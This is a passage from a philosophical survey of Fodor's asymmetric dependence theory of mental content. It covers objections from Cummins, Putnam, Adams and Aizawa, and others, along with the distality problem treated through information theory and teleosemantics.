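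Fodor still has to account for things nobody has encountered. His new answer was that substances that merely seem to be water do not occur in our world or in any world with laws much like ours, so psychology can ignore them. Brook and Stainton object that he relies on two views that are hard to reconcile. Suppose a planet had such a substance, XYZ, in place of water. An Earthling and her duplicate there would be disposed to respond to the two liquids in exactly the same way. If only dispositions determine content, their thoughts have the same content. It seems that Fodor cannot easily hold both that Swampman thinks and that the Earthling and her duplicate think about different liquids.

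### Removing a law

All three versions require the link from foxes to "X" to depend on the link from dogs to "X", and Cummins devised a simple test of this dependence. Suppose that dogs produce a certain look, the doggy look, which in turn produces "X". Foxes in poor light produce the same look, so they also cause "X", and Cummins describes them as poaching on the dogs' route. The model has three links: from dogs to the look, from foxes in poor light to the look, and from the look to "X". Fodor needs the first of the following statements to be true and the second to be false.

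- If dogs did not cause "X", foxes in poor light would not either.
- If foxes in poor light did not cause "X", dogs would not either.

Dogs could stop causing "X" in two ways. The brain might change so that the doggy look no longer produced "X", and then foxes would stop causing it too, as Fodor wants. Or dogs might come to look different, while foxes in poor light still looked the way dogs do now. Then foxes would still cause "X", and the first statement would be false.

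Foxes could also stop causing "X" in two ways. The person might learn to tell foxes from dogs, so that foxes no longer looked doggy to her. Dogs would still cause "X", so the second statement would be false, as Fodor needs. But if foxes stopped because the doggy look no longer caused "X", dogs would stop too. The result therefore depends on how we suppose each law fails.

| How dogs stop causing "X" | How foxes stop causing "X" | Which law depends on which | Content of "X" |
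|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs look different | Foxes look different | Neither on the other | No answer |
| Dogs look different | Brain rewired | Dogs on foxes | *Fox in poor light* |
| Brain rewired | Foxes look different | Foxes on dogs | *Dog* |
| Brain rewired | Brain rewired | Each on the other | No answer |

Only the third row gives *dog*, and to get it we have to rewire the brain in one test and change the look of an animal in the other. The second row also uses a different method for each test, but it gives *fox in poor light*. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against a definition that specifies a different method for each test, but he finds it hard to believe that anyone's symbol means *mouse* because of a pair of conditionals rigged in this way. The objection is strong, because someone who chose the third row on the grounds that "X" means *dog* would be assuming the meaning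 that the condition is supposed to explain.

### Which world is nearest

Philosophers usually settle questions about what would have happened by comparing *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is nearer to ours the more it resembles ours. Fodor disliked such analyses, which he said were "always blowing up in philosophers' faces", but he gave one, which Boghossian quotes. For dogs, its conditions are that there is a world in which only dogs cause "X", and that this world is nearer to ours than any in which other things cause "X" and dogs do not.

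The comparison is needed because "X" is only a firing pattern, and in some possible brain trees cause that pattern and dogs do not. The philosopher Ned Block raised this objection, using the word "cow" as his example. According to Mariano, Fodor replied that such a world differs from ours in two ways, because it breaks the link with cows and separately adds a link with trees. A world with only the first change is nearer to ours.

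This reading handles the small model better than the pair of conditionals does. It excludes worlds in which the doggy look no longer produces "X", because neither animal causes "X" in them. It then uses a single measure of nearness to compare a world in which foxes in poor light have lost the doggy look with one in which dogs have lost it. The first is plausibly nearer, since it may require only that a person has learned to check the tail, while the second requires a change in dogs everywhere. So "X" means *dog*. This answer also depends on a real fact about the person, which is how easily she could learn to tell the two animals apart.

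This answer fails if nobody could learn the difference. Cummins suggests that even experts might do no better than chance at telling shrews from mice, as doctors do with some diseases. The choice is then between changing how shrews look and changing how mice look, and neither change seems smaller. Putnam raises a similar doubt about people who pretend to be soldiers. They cause thoughts of soldiers, and a world in which everyone could infallibly spot them would be very unlike ours. If pretenders did not cause people to say "soldier", Putnam thinks a likelier reason would be that the word meant something else, in which case real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Fodor would have to insist that the world of perfect detection is still closer to ours.

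The possible-worlds reading also brings Fodor closer to the theories he had criticised, because it too requires a situation in which only dogs cause "X". Fodor accepted this, but replied that his rivals think such a situation could arise under the actual laws of nature, while in his theory it could not. It is a law that foxes in poor light cause "X", so any world without that link breaks a law. Boghossian grants the difference but argues that the main objections apply either way.

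### The question about Fido

On Fodor's theory, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" causes "X" only because dogs can, so the question is not part of what "X" means. Asymmetric dependence distinguishes dogs from all the other causes of "X" without treating those causes as errors, so the theory does not imply that a person who thinks "X" in response to the question has made a mistake.

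It is less clear that the dependence exists. A fox at dusk shares the doggy look with dogs, but a question does not. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, reports an argument by Aytekin and Sayan that Fodor fails to distinguish two kinds of cause. Horses make people think of cows because they resemble cows, whereas milk does so without resembling them. If the look of a cow stopped producing thoughts of cows, milk might still produce them. Likewise, in the small model, if the brain were rewired so that the doggy look no longer led to "X", the fox would stop causing "X" but the question would still cause it.

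Comparing the nearness of worlds helps here, at least if we consider the question on its own. The question would stop causing "X" if someone forgot that Fido is a dog's name. Dogs would stop causing it only if she could no longer recognise them by sight, by their bark or by any other sign. The first change is much smaller for anyone who knows dogs well. The reverse may be true for the child who has only read about aardvarks, since a question can make her think of aardvarks and an actual aardvark might not. Fodor could reply that his conditions are not necessary ones, but he would then need another account of what she is thinking about.

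Fodor's condition requires a single world in which *only* dogs cause "X", rather than a separate world for each rival cause. In that world, no question, lead or tin of dog food would ever remind a person of dogs. Such a person's mind would be very different from ours, and that world might well be further from the actual one than a world in which the person had lost the ability to recognise dogs but kept the associations. Boghossian argues that Fodor cannot relax the requirement. If both dogs and foxes caused "X" in some nearby worlds, and both dogs and questions did in others, but dogs were never the only cause, then nothing would distinguish *dog* from a more complicated condition built out of dogs and their rivals.

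The question would lose its effect if dogs lost theirs. A simple explanation is that the person understands the question as one about a dog, and "X" is her symbol for dogs. Fodor can't use this explanation, because the dependence is supposed to give "X" that meaning.

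## Counterexamples to asymmetric dependence, and the replies

The question about Fido causes "X" through what a person knows about dogs, but an electrode can cause "X" without that knowledge. "X" is a pattern of firing in certain neurons, so a surgeon who stimulates those neurons in the right order produces "X", and would do so even if dogs did not cause it.

### Electrodes, drugs and blows to the head

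Adams and Aizawa (1993), in *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"*, call this the Pathologies Problem. Blows to the head, hallucinogenic drugs, brain tumours and chemical imbalances raise it too. One cause that does not depend on dogs is enough to violate Fodor's third condition, and some current or drug could probably set off almost any pattern of firing in a brain. If so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mental symbols rarely or never satisfy the condition, and the theory has little bearing on cognitive science.

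Adams and Aizawa distinguish this problem, in which an electrode acts on the brain as it is, from Block's objection about a possible brain in which trees cause "X". They think Block's objection does not threaten Fodor.

Fodor's 1990 wording limits the problem because it covers only things that *actually* cause "X", and most people have never had an electrode in their brain. But many have had a fever or a knock on the head, and a stray change in a few neurons might set off "X" in anyone. The wording also implies, oddly, that if a surgeon sets off "dog" in a patient just once during an operation, the patient no longer meets the conditions for thinking about dogs, although she understands dogs as well as she did that morning. The 1994 version relies on laws alone, so the mere possibility of an electrode causes the same trouble.

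A natural repair is to count only causes that act through the senses. That excludes the electrode and the tumour, but it also excludes thoughts caused by other thoughts, which Fodor wanted his theory to cover. He could add thoughts to the permitted causes, but he would then need a reason, stated without mentioning meaning, for excluding everything else, and he had hoped to avoid sorting causes into proper and improper ones in advance. Ted Warfield tried a different repair, reinterpreting one of Fodor's conditions and adding a new one. Adams and Aizawa (1994), in *"X" Means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics*, replied that neither change saves the theory.

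In a more recent defence, Uslu argues that drugs and injuries are only "pseudo-causes" because they could not make someone think of a cow unless she already knew what it is like to see one. Uslu compares this with Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and cannot imagine red until she leaves it and sees a tomato. Even if this is true of how people come to have thoughts about cows, Fodor's dependence holds at a time and sets history aside, so it does not matter that the drug could not have worked before the person had seen a cow. There is every reason to think the drug would still work if cows lost their effect on her now. The electrode objection therefore stands against the conditions as Fodor wrote them.

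### Things that nobody can tell apart

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. Let "X" be the symbol for jade in the brain of someone who lived then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers what "X" could mean under asymmetric dependence. If jadeite stopped causing "X", nephrite would stop too, and vice versa, because the person responds to both in the same way. Each link depends on the other, so "X" means neither mineral. It cannot mean *jade* either, because the link between jade and "X" would fail if either of the other two did.

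Fodor must treat jade and jadeite as competing candidates, even though every piece of jadeite is a piece of jade. If a candidate did not have to compete with its own varieties, *dog or fox* would not have to compete with *dog*, since every dog is a dog or a fox, and the disjunction problem would return.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same difficulty. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, an imaginary substance that looks like water. Fodor agrees with Putnam that an Earthling's symbol for water applies only to H₂O, and that her exact duplicate's symbol on Twin Earth applies only to XYZ. But an Earthling who travelled to Twin Earth would call XYZ "water", so Fodor must explain why her symbol does not mean *H₂O or XYZ*.

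Fodor's answer in 1990, which Rønning examines in detail, is that people intend to apply their symbols for natural kinds only to stuff of the same kind as the local samples. The Earthling's samples are all H₂O, so she would apply her symbol to XYZ only if she mistook it for H₂O. If she learned to tell the two apart and kept her intention, she would stop applying the symbol to XYZ but go on applying it to H₂O. The link with XYZ can therefore fail while the link with H₂O survives, which is the asymmetry Fodor needs.

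The answer depends on all the local samples being of one kind. Lynne Rudder Baker challenged Fodor with a case in which two kinds that nobody distinguishes exist side by side, as jadeite and nephrite do. Fodor accepts that if nobody could ever discover the difference, the symbol applies to both. Rønning points out that this makes content depend partly on what people can find out. It is sensible to say that "jade" applies to both minerals, but this does not follow from Fodor's conditions, because the symbol's links with the two minerals still depend on each other.

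An intention to stick to one kind of stuff also has content. Rønning notes that this is awkward for Fodor in particular, who believes that a creature could in principle have only one contentful state. If a symbol for water requires an intention about kinds, no creature could have that symbol alone. Fodor could perhaps give up this belief and keep asymmetric dependence, but he would still have to explain where the intention gets its content. His later claim that look-alikes such as XYZ do not occur in worlds like ours does not answer the objection for jadeite and nephrite, which do occur.

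### What makes the dependence hold

The appeal to intentions points to a more general problem. "X" is a set of neurochemical events, and we would expect many different things to be able to cause them. Fodor must therefore explain why foxes can cause "X" only because dogs can. The obvious explanation, that "X" means *dog* and the person associates foxes with dogs, would make his theory circular, because he introduced the dependence to explain why "X" means *dog*. Several critics raised this objection in the 1990s, including Seager (*Fodor's Theory of Content*, 1993), Wallis (*Asymmetric Dependence, Representation, and Cognitive Science*, 1995), Martha Gibson, and Adams and Aizawa.

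Fodor replies that he does not have to explain why the dependence holds. He set out to state, in non-semantic terms, a sufficient condition for "X" to mean *dog*. Consisting of H₂O is sufficient to make a liquid water, however the hydrogen and oxygen came to combine. Similarly, if the dependence is sufficient for meaning, it doesn't matter whether the person's intentions, habits or brain wiring produced it.

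This is correct about sufficient conditions, but it may not be enough for a theory of content. A doctor can recognise measles by its spots, and can describe the spots without using the word "measles", but measles does not consist in having spots. If the only states that meet Fodor's conditions are ones that already mean something, the dependence could likewise be a symptom of meaning. To dispel this suspicion, Fodor needs at least one mechanism that produces the dependence without relying on what "X" means.

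There may be a mechanism for the fox case that we can describe without mentioning meaning. A fox in poor light causes "X" because it looks like a dog, and this requires only that the doggy look causes "X". The mechanism doesn't settle whether the dependence runs in one direction, since Cummins showed that the answer varies with how we imagine each link failing.

The question about Fido is harder, because the simplest mechanism is that the person understands the question, and understanding already involves content. Fodor could instead compare how easily each link might break. But then whether "X" meant *dog* would depend on whether her memory of Fido was more fragile than her ability to recognise dogs, which seems irrelevant to what she is thinking about.

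One critic argued in 2000 that even a promising answer to the circularity objection would fail because Fodor had tried to solve every problem for a naturalistic theory at once. The critic suggested that asymmetric dependence might still prove attractive if its defenders chose more carefully which problems to apply it to. The fox and question cases support this diagnosis. Fodor wanted one condition to explain both mistakes in perception and why a thought keeps its content when another thought causes it. Asymmetric dependence has some chance of explaining the first without presupposing meaning, but much less chance of explaining the second.

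### Meaning in the wrong places

In the electrode and jade cases, the conditions are too strong, so the theory assigns no content to a symbol that has content. Fodor can tolerate some cases like these, because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient. A state that met all the conditions but meant nothing would be more damaging. Seager argues that the theory cannot avoid the absurd result that everything with a cause is meaningful. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, also deny that Fodor's conditions are both sufficient and naturalistic.

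Rønning quotes Fodor's statement of the problem: "Information is ubiquitous but not robust; meaning is robust but not ubiquitous." Fodor dealt with causal chains, such as the one from lightning to fire to a charred tree, by requiring that the effect sometimes occur without the middle link. He also considered laws that depend on an underlying mechanism. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster because burning fuel pushes the pistons. If burning fuel did not push the pistons, the accelerator would not work, but if someone disconnected the accelerator, burning fuel would still push the pistons. The first law therefore depends asymmetrically on the second, yet the movement of a piston does not mean *burning fuel*. Fodor replies that his theory compares only laws about what causes the same thing, "X", whereas one of these laws is about the car's speed and the other is about the pistons'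 movement.

This reply assumes that "X" is a symbol, so it raises Rønning's worry about smoke again. To show that smoke means nothing, Fodor would need a separate account of which physical things are symbols, and he doesn't provide one.

A drinks machine suggests that Fodor's four conditions may not be sufficient for meaning. The machine releases a can whenever something of roughly the right size and weight drops through the slot. Coins have done this many times, and so have a few metal washers that weigh almost the same. Slightly tighter limits would make the machine reject washers and still accept coins, whereas making it accept washers and reject coins would take a larger change. So washers release cans only because coins do, and not the reverse. If nobody has ever got a can out by kicking the machine, the release of a can seems to meet all four conditions for meaning *coin*. But the release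 of a can is not a thought about coins, and it isn't mistaken when a washer causes it.

Fodor might reply that engineers designed the machine to respond to coins, so any meaning it has derives from them. But his conditions do not mention designers, and he accepted that Swampman has thoughts from the moment Swampman appears. He would therefore find it hard to deny that a drinks machine that came together by chance has states with meaning. He could instead accept that the machine has a very primitive representation of coins. He would then need something other than asymmetric dependence, such as the part a state plays in reasoning, to distinguish our thoughts from the machine's workings.

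Voltolini (1998), in *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning*, argues that some dependencies of Fodor's kind have nothing to do with meaning, and that others would change a symbol's meaning when it should stay the same. Uslu reports an example from Aytekin and Sayan that leads to a similar conclusion. In a variant of it, a glass of milk makes someone think of cows, and would do so even if she no longer recognised cows. A glass of white paint also makes her think of cows, but only because it looks like milk. The link with paint depends asymmetrically on the link with milk, so milk has the kind of priority over paint that is supposed to pick out a symbol's content.

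Uslu answers that milk does depend on cows, because nobody would know what cow's milk was if there were no cows. Uslu adds that if a car makes someone think of cows, there must be some connection, such as a childhood accident in which a car hit a cow. This explains how such links arise, but a link's origin does not show that it would fail now if cows stopped making the person think of cows.

### Putnam on counterfactuals and causes

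In *A Theory of Reference*, a chapter of *Renewing Philosophy*, Putnam criticizes the notions Fodor uses to state his theory. If asked what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", Putnam would want to know which situation was meant. He might know what to say if it was one in which "cat" referred to something else. But Fodor cannot describe the situation that way, because he is trying to define reference. He has to assume that there is already a fact about what would happen.

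Putnam also doubts that this fact would favour Fodor. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and the most likely situation in which they did not might be one in which most people had no idea what cats looked like. Cats would not make those people say "cat" either, so the dependence would run both ways. Putnam suggests on Fodor's behalf that the law may require only that cats *sometimes* make people say "cat", since a few biologists would still recognise one. This reply helps with a word that a whole community shares, but not with a symbol "X" in one person's brain. If that person does not know what dogs look like, a biologist's knowledge will not make the sight of a dog cause "X" in her.

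Putnam argues that the truth of even an everyday counterfactual depends partly on the speaker's intentions, which Fodor is not allowed to mention. For example, we say that a lump of sugar would have dissolved if we had put it in the coffee. The law that sugar dissolves in hot coffee, other things being equal, does not guarantee this, since the lump might have been abnormal. The laws of physics also allow extremely unlikely situations in which it stays whole. In Putnam's view, we ignore such situations because they are too far-fetched to be relevant to what the speaker meant.

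Fodor's view that connections between properties are more basic than counterfactuals does little to answer the counterexamples, because it is hard to see how anyone could tell which law depends on which without asking what would happen if one of them failed.

Putnam makes a similar complaint about the word "cause". If a man with high blood pressure eats badly and has a heart attack, we may say that his diet caused it or that his blood pressure did, depending on what interests us. If a pressure cooker explodes, we blame the stuck valve and not the lack of a hole elsewhere in the pot, although a hole would also have prevented the explosion. Being interested in something requires being able to think about it, so Putnam concludes that the ordinary notion of a cause already involves aboutness.

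This argument seems weaker than the one about counterfactuals. Our interests may determine which cause we mention, but the valve and the solid walls both contributed to the explosion regardless of our interests. Still, Fodor cannot simply count every contributing factor as a cause. Putnam points out that the past behaviour of English speakers contributes to every present use of the word "cat". If cats stopped causing people to say "cat", past speakers would still have contributed to their saying it. But without those speakers the word would not exist, and cats could not cause anyone to say it. The link between cats and the word therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between past speakers and the word, while Fodor needs the reverse. For a symbol in the brain, the blood supply would play the same part as past speakers.

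Fodor would presumably deny that any law links the blood supply to "X" in particular, since every other thought requires blood too. That is plausible, but it relies heavily on the notion of a law, which he leaves undefined. In *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* (2012), Aytekin and Sayan find a further difficulty here, about which of a thing's properties are responsible when it causes a symbol. A dog, for instance, affects the eye through its shape and colouring, but Fodor needs it to cause "X" by virtue of being a dog.

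Fodor's general defence is that geologists and evolutionary biologists also rely on causes, counterfactuals and laws that hold other things being equal, so a theory of content may use them too. Putnam agrees that these sciences need such notions, and infers that human interests have a place even in our descriptions of rocks. If Putnam is right, Fodor has not reduced meaning to something wholly independent of minds, though geology's descriptions of rocks are not wholly independent of minds either. The objection is to Fodor's larger philosophical ambition. Someone who wanted only a reliable procedure for assigning contents could accept it, provided that the counterfactuals had definite truth values.

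### Explanation in place of counterfactuals

Georges Rey has developed a successor to Fodor's theory that keeps the asymmetry. Rey argues that Fodor's purely referential dependencies need something more "cognitive", both to settle what a symbol refers to and to give content a serious role in psychology. The proposal, called BasicAsymmetries, appears in the 2020 book *Representation of Language*. Dupre's review, which has the same title, explains that a symbol gets its content from whichever of its properties ultimately explains the rest of its use. For example, people call a short, aggressive man "a Napoleon" because the name refers to Napoleon Bonaparte, who was supposedly short and aggressive. The use of the name for Bonaparte is basic because it does not depend in turn on the use for other such men.

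This change could help with the electrode case. The current sets off "X" whether or not dogs can, but the patient's behaviour also needs explaining. If she says she is thinking of a dog, she says so because of how "X" is connected with dogs. The connection between "X" and electrodes explains nothing else she does with "X". The change helps less with the jade case, because neither mineral's effect on "X" explains the other's.

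Dupre questions how widely the theory applies. Rey allows the explanation to lie in a symbol's role inside the mind, with no link to anything outside, as with the symbol for *and*. Dupre objects that a description of the internal processing is then a complete explanation, and that saying the symbol represents something adds nothing to it.

The circularity objection also remains. In the example, people can use "Napoleon" for short, aggressive men because the name already *refers* to Bonaparte. This explains well how a word acquired a second use, but to explain in the same way why "X" means *dog*, Rey would have to describe the basic fact about "X" without saying that it refers to anything.

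## Which link in the causal chain is represented

Even a theory that excluded foxes, electrodes and questions would still have to deal with the causes that lie between the dog and "X". Light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and then "X" fires. The image and the signals are also causes of "X", even when nothing has gone wrong. The distality problem is to explain why "X" means the dog and not one of these nearer causes.

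Roche and Sober explain in *Disjunction and Distality* how this problem differs from the disjunction problem. *Dog* and *dog or fox* both describe the animal present at a given moment, and the first logically entails the second. The dog and its retinal image, by contrast, are separate things, and the dog causes the image. A theory may allow that some thoughts are about retinal images, as an optician's sometimes are, but it should not imply that nobody can think about anything further away.

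### Why the nearest link is the strongest

In the 1,000 encounters, 285 dogs and 15 foxes set off "X". Suppose that these 300 animals, and nothing else, cast a doggy image on the person's retina. (The other 15 dogs were half hidden.) Suppose also that the optic nerve fails to transmit one such image in five, so "X" now fires only 240 times, for 228 dogs and 12 foxes.

| Candidate K | P("X" given K) | P(K given "X") | Mutual information (bits) |
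|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nerve signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Doggy image | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Dog | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The dog comes last on every measure. For mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, this does not depend on the numbers chosen. A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* covers every chain of this kind:

> If "X" depends on K only through S, then I("X"; K) ≤ I("X"; S).

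Here K is whether there is a dog and S is whether there is a doggy image. "Only through" means that once we know whether the image is there, finding out whether a dog cast it does not change the probability of "X". The proof is short, because we can add up the information that K and S together share with "X" in either order:

> I("X"; S) + I("X"; K | S) = I("X"; K) + I("X"; S | K)

The second term on the left is the information about "X" that the dog adds once we know about the image, which is zero. The last term is the information the image adds once we know about the dog, and it cannot be negative. So the image shares at least as much information with "X" as the dog does. In the example it shares 0.11 bits more, because some dogs cast no doggy image and some foxes do.

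Rupert's rule, which chooses the kind with the highest success rate in causing "X", runs into the same trouble. Roche and Sober use an equation that, for this case, comes to:

> P("X" | dog) − P("X") = [P("X" | image) − P("X")] × [P(image | dog) − P(image)] / [1 − P(image)]

With the numbers above, the image raises the probability of "X" by 0.56. The rest of the right-hand side is 0.65/0.70, so the dog raises the probability by only 0.52. That fraction is less than 1 unless every dog casts the image.

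Rupert could reply that only natural kinds may compete and that retinal images are not natural kinds. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, think this leaves him with a dilemma. If states of the eye and brain count as natural kinds, as they probably do on Rupert's broad definition, they win the competition. If they do not, no thought covered by the rule could be about them, although some mental states seem to represent the body or other parts of the brain.

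Artiga and Sebastián also discuss a region of the brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Its cells respond to faces by way of cells in the thalamus, an earlier stage of the visual pathway. If a state represented whatever it was most strongly correlated with, the region would represent activity in the thalamus. Eliasmith tries to prevent this by excluding any candidate that the brain's computations connect to the state in question. This rule still leaves the light outside the eye as a candidate. The rule may also be circular, since many people define computations as operations on representations.

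### Solving both problems at once

Perhaps some other measure would favour the dog. Roche and Sober searched among theories that use only causes and probabilities, starting with eight rules. Each rule concerns either the probability of a candidate given "X" or the probability of "X" given the candidate, and places one of four requirements on it. Under their very lenient test, a rule can handle a problem if it selects the right content under even one possible assignment of probabilities.

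| Demand on the probability | Applied to P(K given "X") | Applied to P("X" given K) |
|---|---|---|
| It equals 1 | Handles neither problem | Handles disjunction only |
| It is higher than usual | Handles disjunction only | Handles disjunction only |
| It is higher than any rival's | Handles distality only | Handles disjunction only |
| It rises more than any rival's | Handles disjunction only | Handles disjunction only |

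The only rule that can handle distality selects whatever is most probable given "X". In Roche and Sober's example, the object is present about 25% of the time and the nearer cause about 15%. When the belief occurs, these figures rise to 68% and 63%. The nearer cause's probability increases more, but the object's remains higher because it started higher. The rule fails on the disjunction problem because it also favors common conditions there, and *dog or fox* is always at least as probable as *dog*.

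Combining the rules with "and" or "or" produces another 240 rules, none of which can handle both problems. Roche and Sober found the same for rules based on mutual information and on the standard correlation coefficient. They did find one measure that handles both problems, the square of the candidate's probability given "X" minus the square of its unconditional probability. They do not recommend it, partly because it selects the disjunction again whenever both animals make "X" more likely.

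Roche and Sober think it would be premature to give up, since many measures remain untested. But a measure that ranks candidates by how well they predict "X" will tend to rank highest whatever "X" depends on most directly, so a successful measure would have to rank them on some other basis. In their example, the dog's advantage came from being common, which has no obvious connection with meaning. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (Roche and Sober 2019) uses the Akaike criterion to solve "epistemological" versions of both problems. That may help an observer decide which content to attribute to "X", but a theory of content must also explain what would make the attribution true.

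### Images and asymmetric dependence

Fodor's theory does not rank causes by probability, so these results do not apply to it directly, but the causal chain raises another problem for it. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs can cause "X" through only one kind of image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if this image stopped causing "X", dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing "X", while the image, whatever produced it, would still cause "X". The law about dogs therefore depends asymmetrically on the law about the image, so on his theory "X" means the image.

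Fodor could repeat the reply about causal chains that Rønning quotes, and say that "X" cannot mean a link that is present whenever "X" occurs. But the question about Fido can cause "X" when there is no doggy image on anyone's retina, so for human thinkers this reply does not exclude the image as the meaning of "X". Even if it did, the connection between dogs and "X" would still depend on the connection between the image and "X", so "X" would mean nothing.

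Dogs look different from the front and from the side, and they also bark and smell. Fodor argued in 1990 that, because of this variety, the link between dogs and "X" does not depend on any single look, sound or smell. It depends at most on an open-ended disjunction of them. Fodor did not think a simple mental symbol could mean such a disjunction, so he took "X" to mean *dog*.

Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenged Fodor's reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. In their encyclopedia entry, they argue that the variety of sensory images dogs produce changes the problem without solving it. If one look stopped causing "X", dogs would still cause it by barking, so the law that dogs cause "X" does not depend on that look. But if dogs changed in look, sound and smell, they would stop causing "X", while the old looks and sounds would still cause it. No law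 is then basic, and on Fodor's theory "X" means nothing. Showing that "X" cannot mean the disjunction of these images does not make the law about dogs basic.

Fodor could object to how this argument breaks the law about dogs. Changing every dog in every respect that the senses can detect would be an enormous departure from the actual world. A change in the person's brain would be smaller, and after it doggy looks and barks would have no effect either. Each look's effect would then depend on the effect of dogs, while the effect of dogs would not depend on any one look, which is the asymmetry Fodor wants. The whole disjunction of looks and barks would remain a rival, because it and the dogs would lose their effect together, but Fodor's refusal to allow open-ended disjunctions would help against it.

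This defence is better than it may seem, but it depends on a particular choice about how each law fails, and Cummins had already shown how much that choice can matter. It also does not fit the version of the theory that requires a world in which only dogs cause "X", because in any world where dogs cause "X" through the senses, their looks and barks cause it too.

### Several routes to one dog

Dretske had used the variety of routes differently in "Misrepresentation", in an argument that Garson sets out and defends in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. Dretske admitted that if an animal has only one way of detecting something, like the bacterium with its magnet, there is no principled reason to choose the distant cause over the near one. But suppose a dog can set off "X" either by its look or by its bark. Since either can cause "X", it means neither the look nor the bark. Dretske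 concludes that it means the dog, which causes both.

On these numbers, he is partly right. Take the original 1,000 encounters, with a nerve that misses nothing, and suppose that 150 of the 285 dogs set off "X" only by their look and 135 only by their bark, while the 15 foxes did so by their look. If those looks and barks occurred at no other time, *dog* shares 0.69 bits with "X", more than either nearer cause, since the look shares 0.35 and the bark 0.27. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because "X" no longer depends on the dog through the look alone. It depends on the dog through the look and the bark together, and *doggy look or bark* shares 0.88 bits, so having several routes has turned the distality problem into a disjunction problem.

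Dretske answered that some animals keep learning new signs of the same thing. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat that can already see and hear rattlesnakes learns to recognise their smell. Similarly, a child may come to think of dogs when she smells wet fur or hears a lead jingle. Any list of triggers for "X" will soon be out of date, but "X" can still mean *dog* as the list grows.

Dretske spoke as if "X" also had a second content, which changed with the list. Garson thinks Dretske should have denied this, because content depends on function and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to one particular list. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning adds.

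But the description "whatever stimuli learning adds" also stays the same as the list grows, and it describes stimuli, not dogs. So "X" might mean *a stimulus that experience has linked to the earlier triggers*. To rule this out, Garson could say that learning has the function of adding signs *of dogs*, and not just anything that accompanies the old signs. That is plausible, since a sign of a dog is useful only if a dog is likely to be there. But then the function of learning, rather than the number of routes, secures the right content.

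### Constancy

Even a single sense can provide many routes. Certain cells in a toad's brain respond to small, worm-like objects. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar repeats an example in which the cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina spans 2° or, when the object is much closer, 32°. This is *perceptual constancy*, in which the response to an object stays the same while the stimulation changes.

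Peter Schulte uses constancy to solve the distality problem for perceptual states. He argues that the object is present on all the normal occasions when the toad's cells fire, but no single pattern on the retina is. To exclude the disjunction of all the patterns, he adds that the content must be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several causes are equally natural, he chooses the most immediate.

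Schulte's appeal to constancy gives the right answer if we extend it to "X". "X" fires for a dog across a field and for a dog at one's feet, in sun and in shade, and these occasions have the dog in common. Someone who takes a hologram for a dog has therefore made a mistake. Garson replies that constancy is just one way for many stimuli to produce one response, so Schulte has given no reason to prefer constancy to Dretske's more general idea. Garson also finds the naturalness condition plausible but ad hoc. That seems a little harsh, because statistical theories need a condition of this kind anyway to exclude the content *dog, or fox in poor light*.

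Balthazar has a more serious objection, which is that something in the stimulation does stay the same. Imagine a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it, next to a grey surface that reflects half. If the light has an intensity of 6, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the light drops to 3, the eye receives 3 and 1.5. The amounts have changed, but the white surface still sends more light than the grey one. A simple visual system could achieve constancy by treating the brightest region as white. Whenever it correctly saw the surface as white, the light from that surface would also be the brightest light reaching the eye. (The system would fail in uneven light. With an intensity of 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye would receive 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface would look white.)

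Real visual systems are more complicated, but Balthazar argues that they too rely on constant features of the stimulation. If so, Schulte's theory again leaves two candidates for what is represented, the colour of the surface and a relation between parts of the incoming light. Balthazar argues that we cannot call the colour more natural on the grounds that it is not a relation, because an object's effect on light also depends on relations, such as the energy gap between an electron and the next orbital open to it.

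Some feature of this kind must exist whenever a brain reliably recognises something through the senses, because the brain has no other information to use. But the feature need not be simple. For the white surface, it has a short description. For dogs, which someone may see from any side or hear through a door, the shortest description may be *stimulation of the kind that dogs produce*, which itself mentions dogs. Naturalness is therefore a stronger reason to prefer *dog* to its nearer causes than to prefer *white* to its nearer causes, although Schulte designed his theory for perception and not for concepts like *dog*.

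### What a response is good for

Neander bases content on what a perceptual system has the function of responding to. A visual system responds to objects *by* responding to light. Neander saw that if natural selection favoured doing one thing by means of another, it favoured both, so the system has both functions. The fact that a rabbit's survival depends on dogs, and not on what happens to its retina, therefore does not show that a state in its brain has the function of registering dogs alone.

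Neander therefore added a rule about the direction of information. A retinal image carries information about the object that produced it, but the object carries no information about the image, since the object may be out of sight. When one candidate carries information about another but not the reverse, the rule selects the second. This favours the dog over the image, provided that, on her notion of information, the image can carry information about dogs even if a fox occasionally produces it.

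Schulte thinks Neander's rule can also assign content that is too far from the senses. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because toads need potassium. Red carries information about potassium, so the rule could imply that the toad's state represents potassium, although Neander holds that perception represents surface features such as colour. Garson answers that everyone agrees the toad represents the insect and the dispute is over which of the insect's properties it represents, so this is not a distality problem. Garson would keep Neander's general theory but replace her rule with Dretske's solution.

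Artiga and Sebastián also think that function could help, since a state might have the function of representing something distant even though it correlates better with something near. But they doubt that information would then explain much. If a state usually correlates best with its nearest cause but usually represents something further away, the strength of the correlation does not explain what the state represents.

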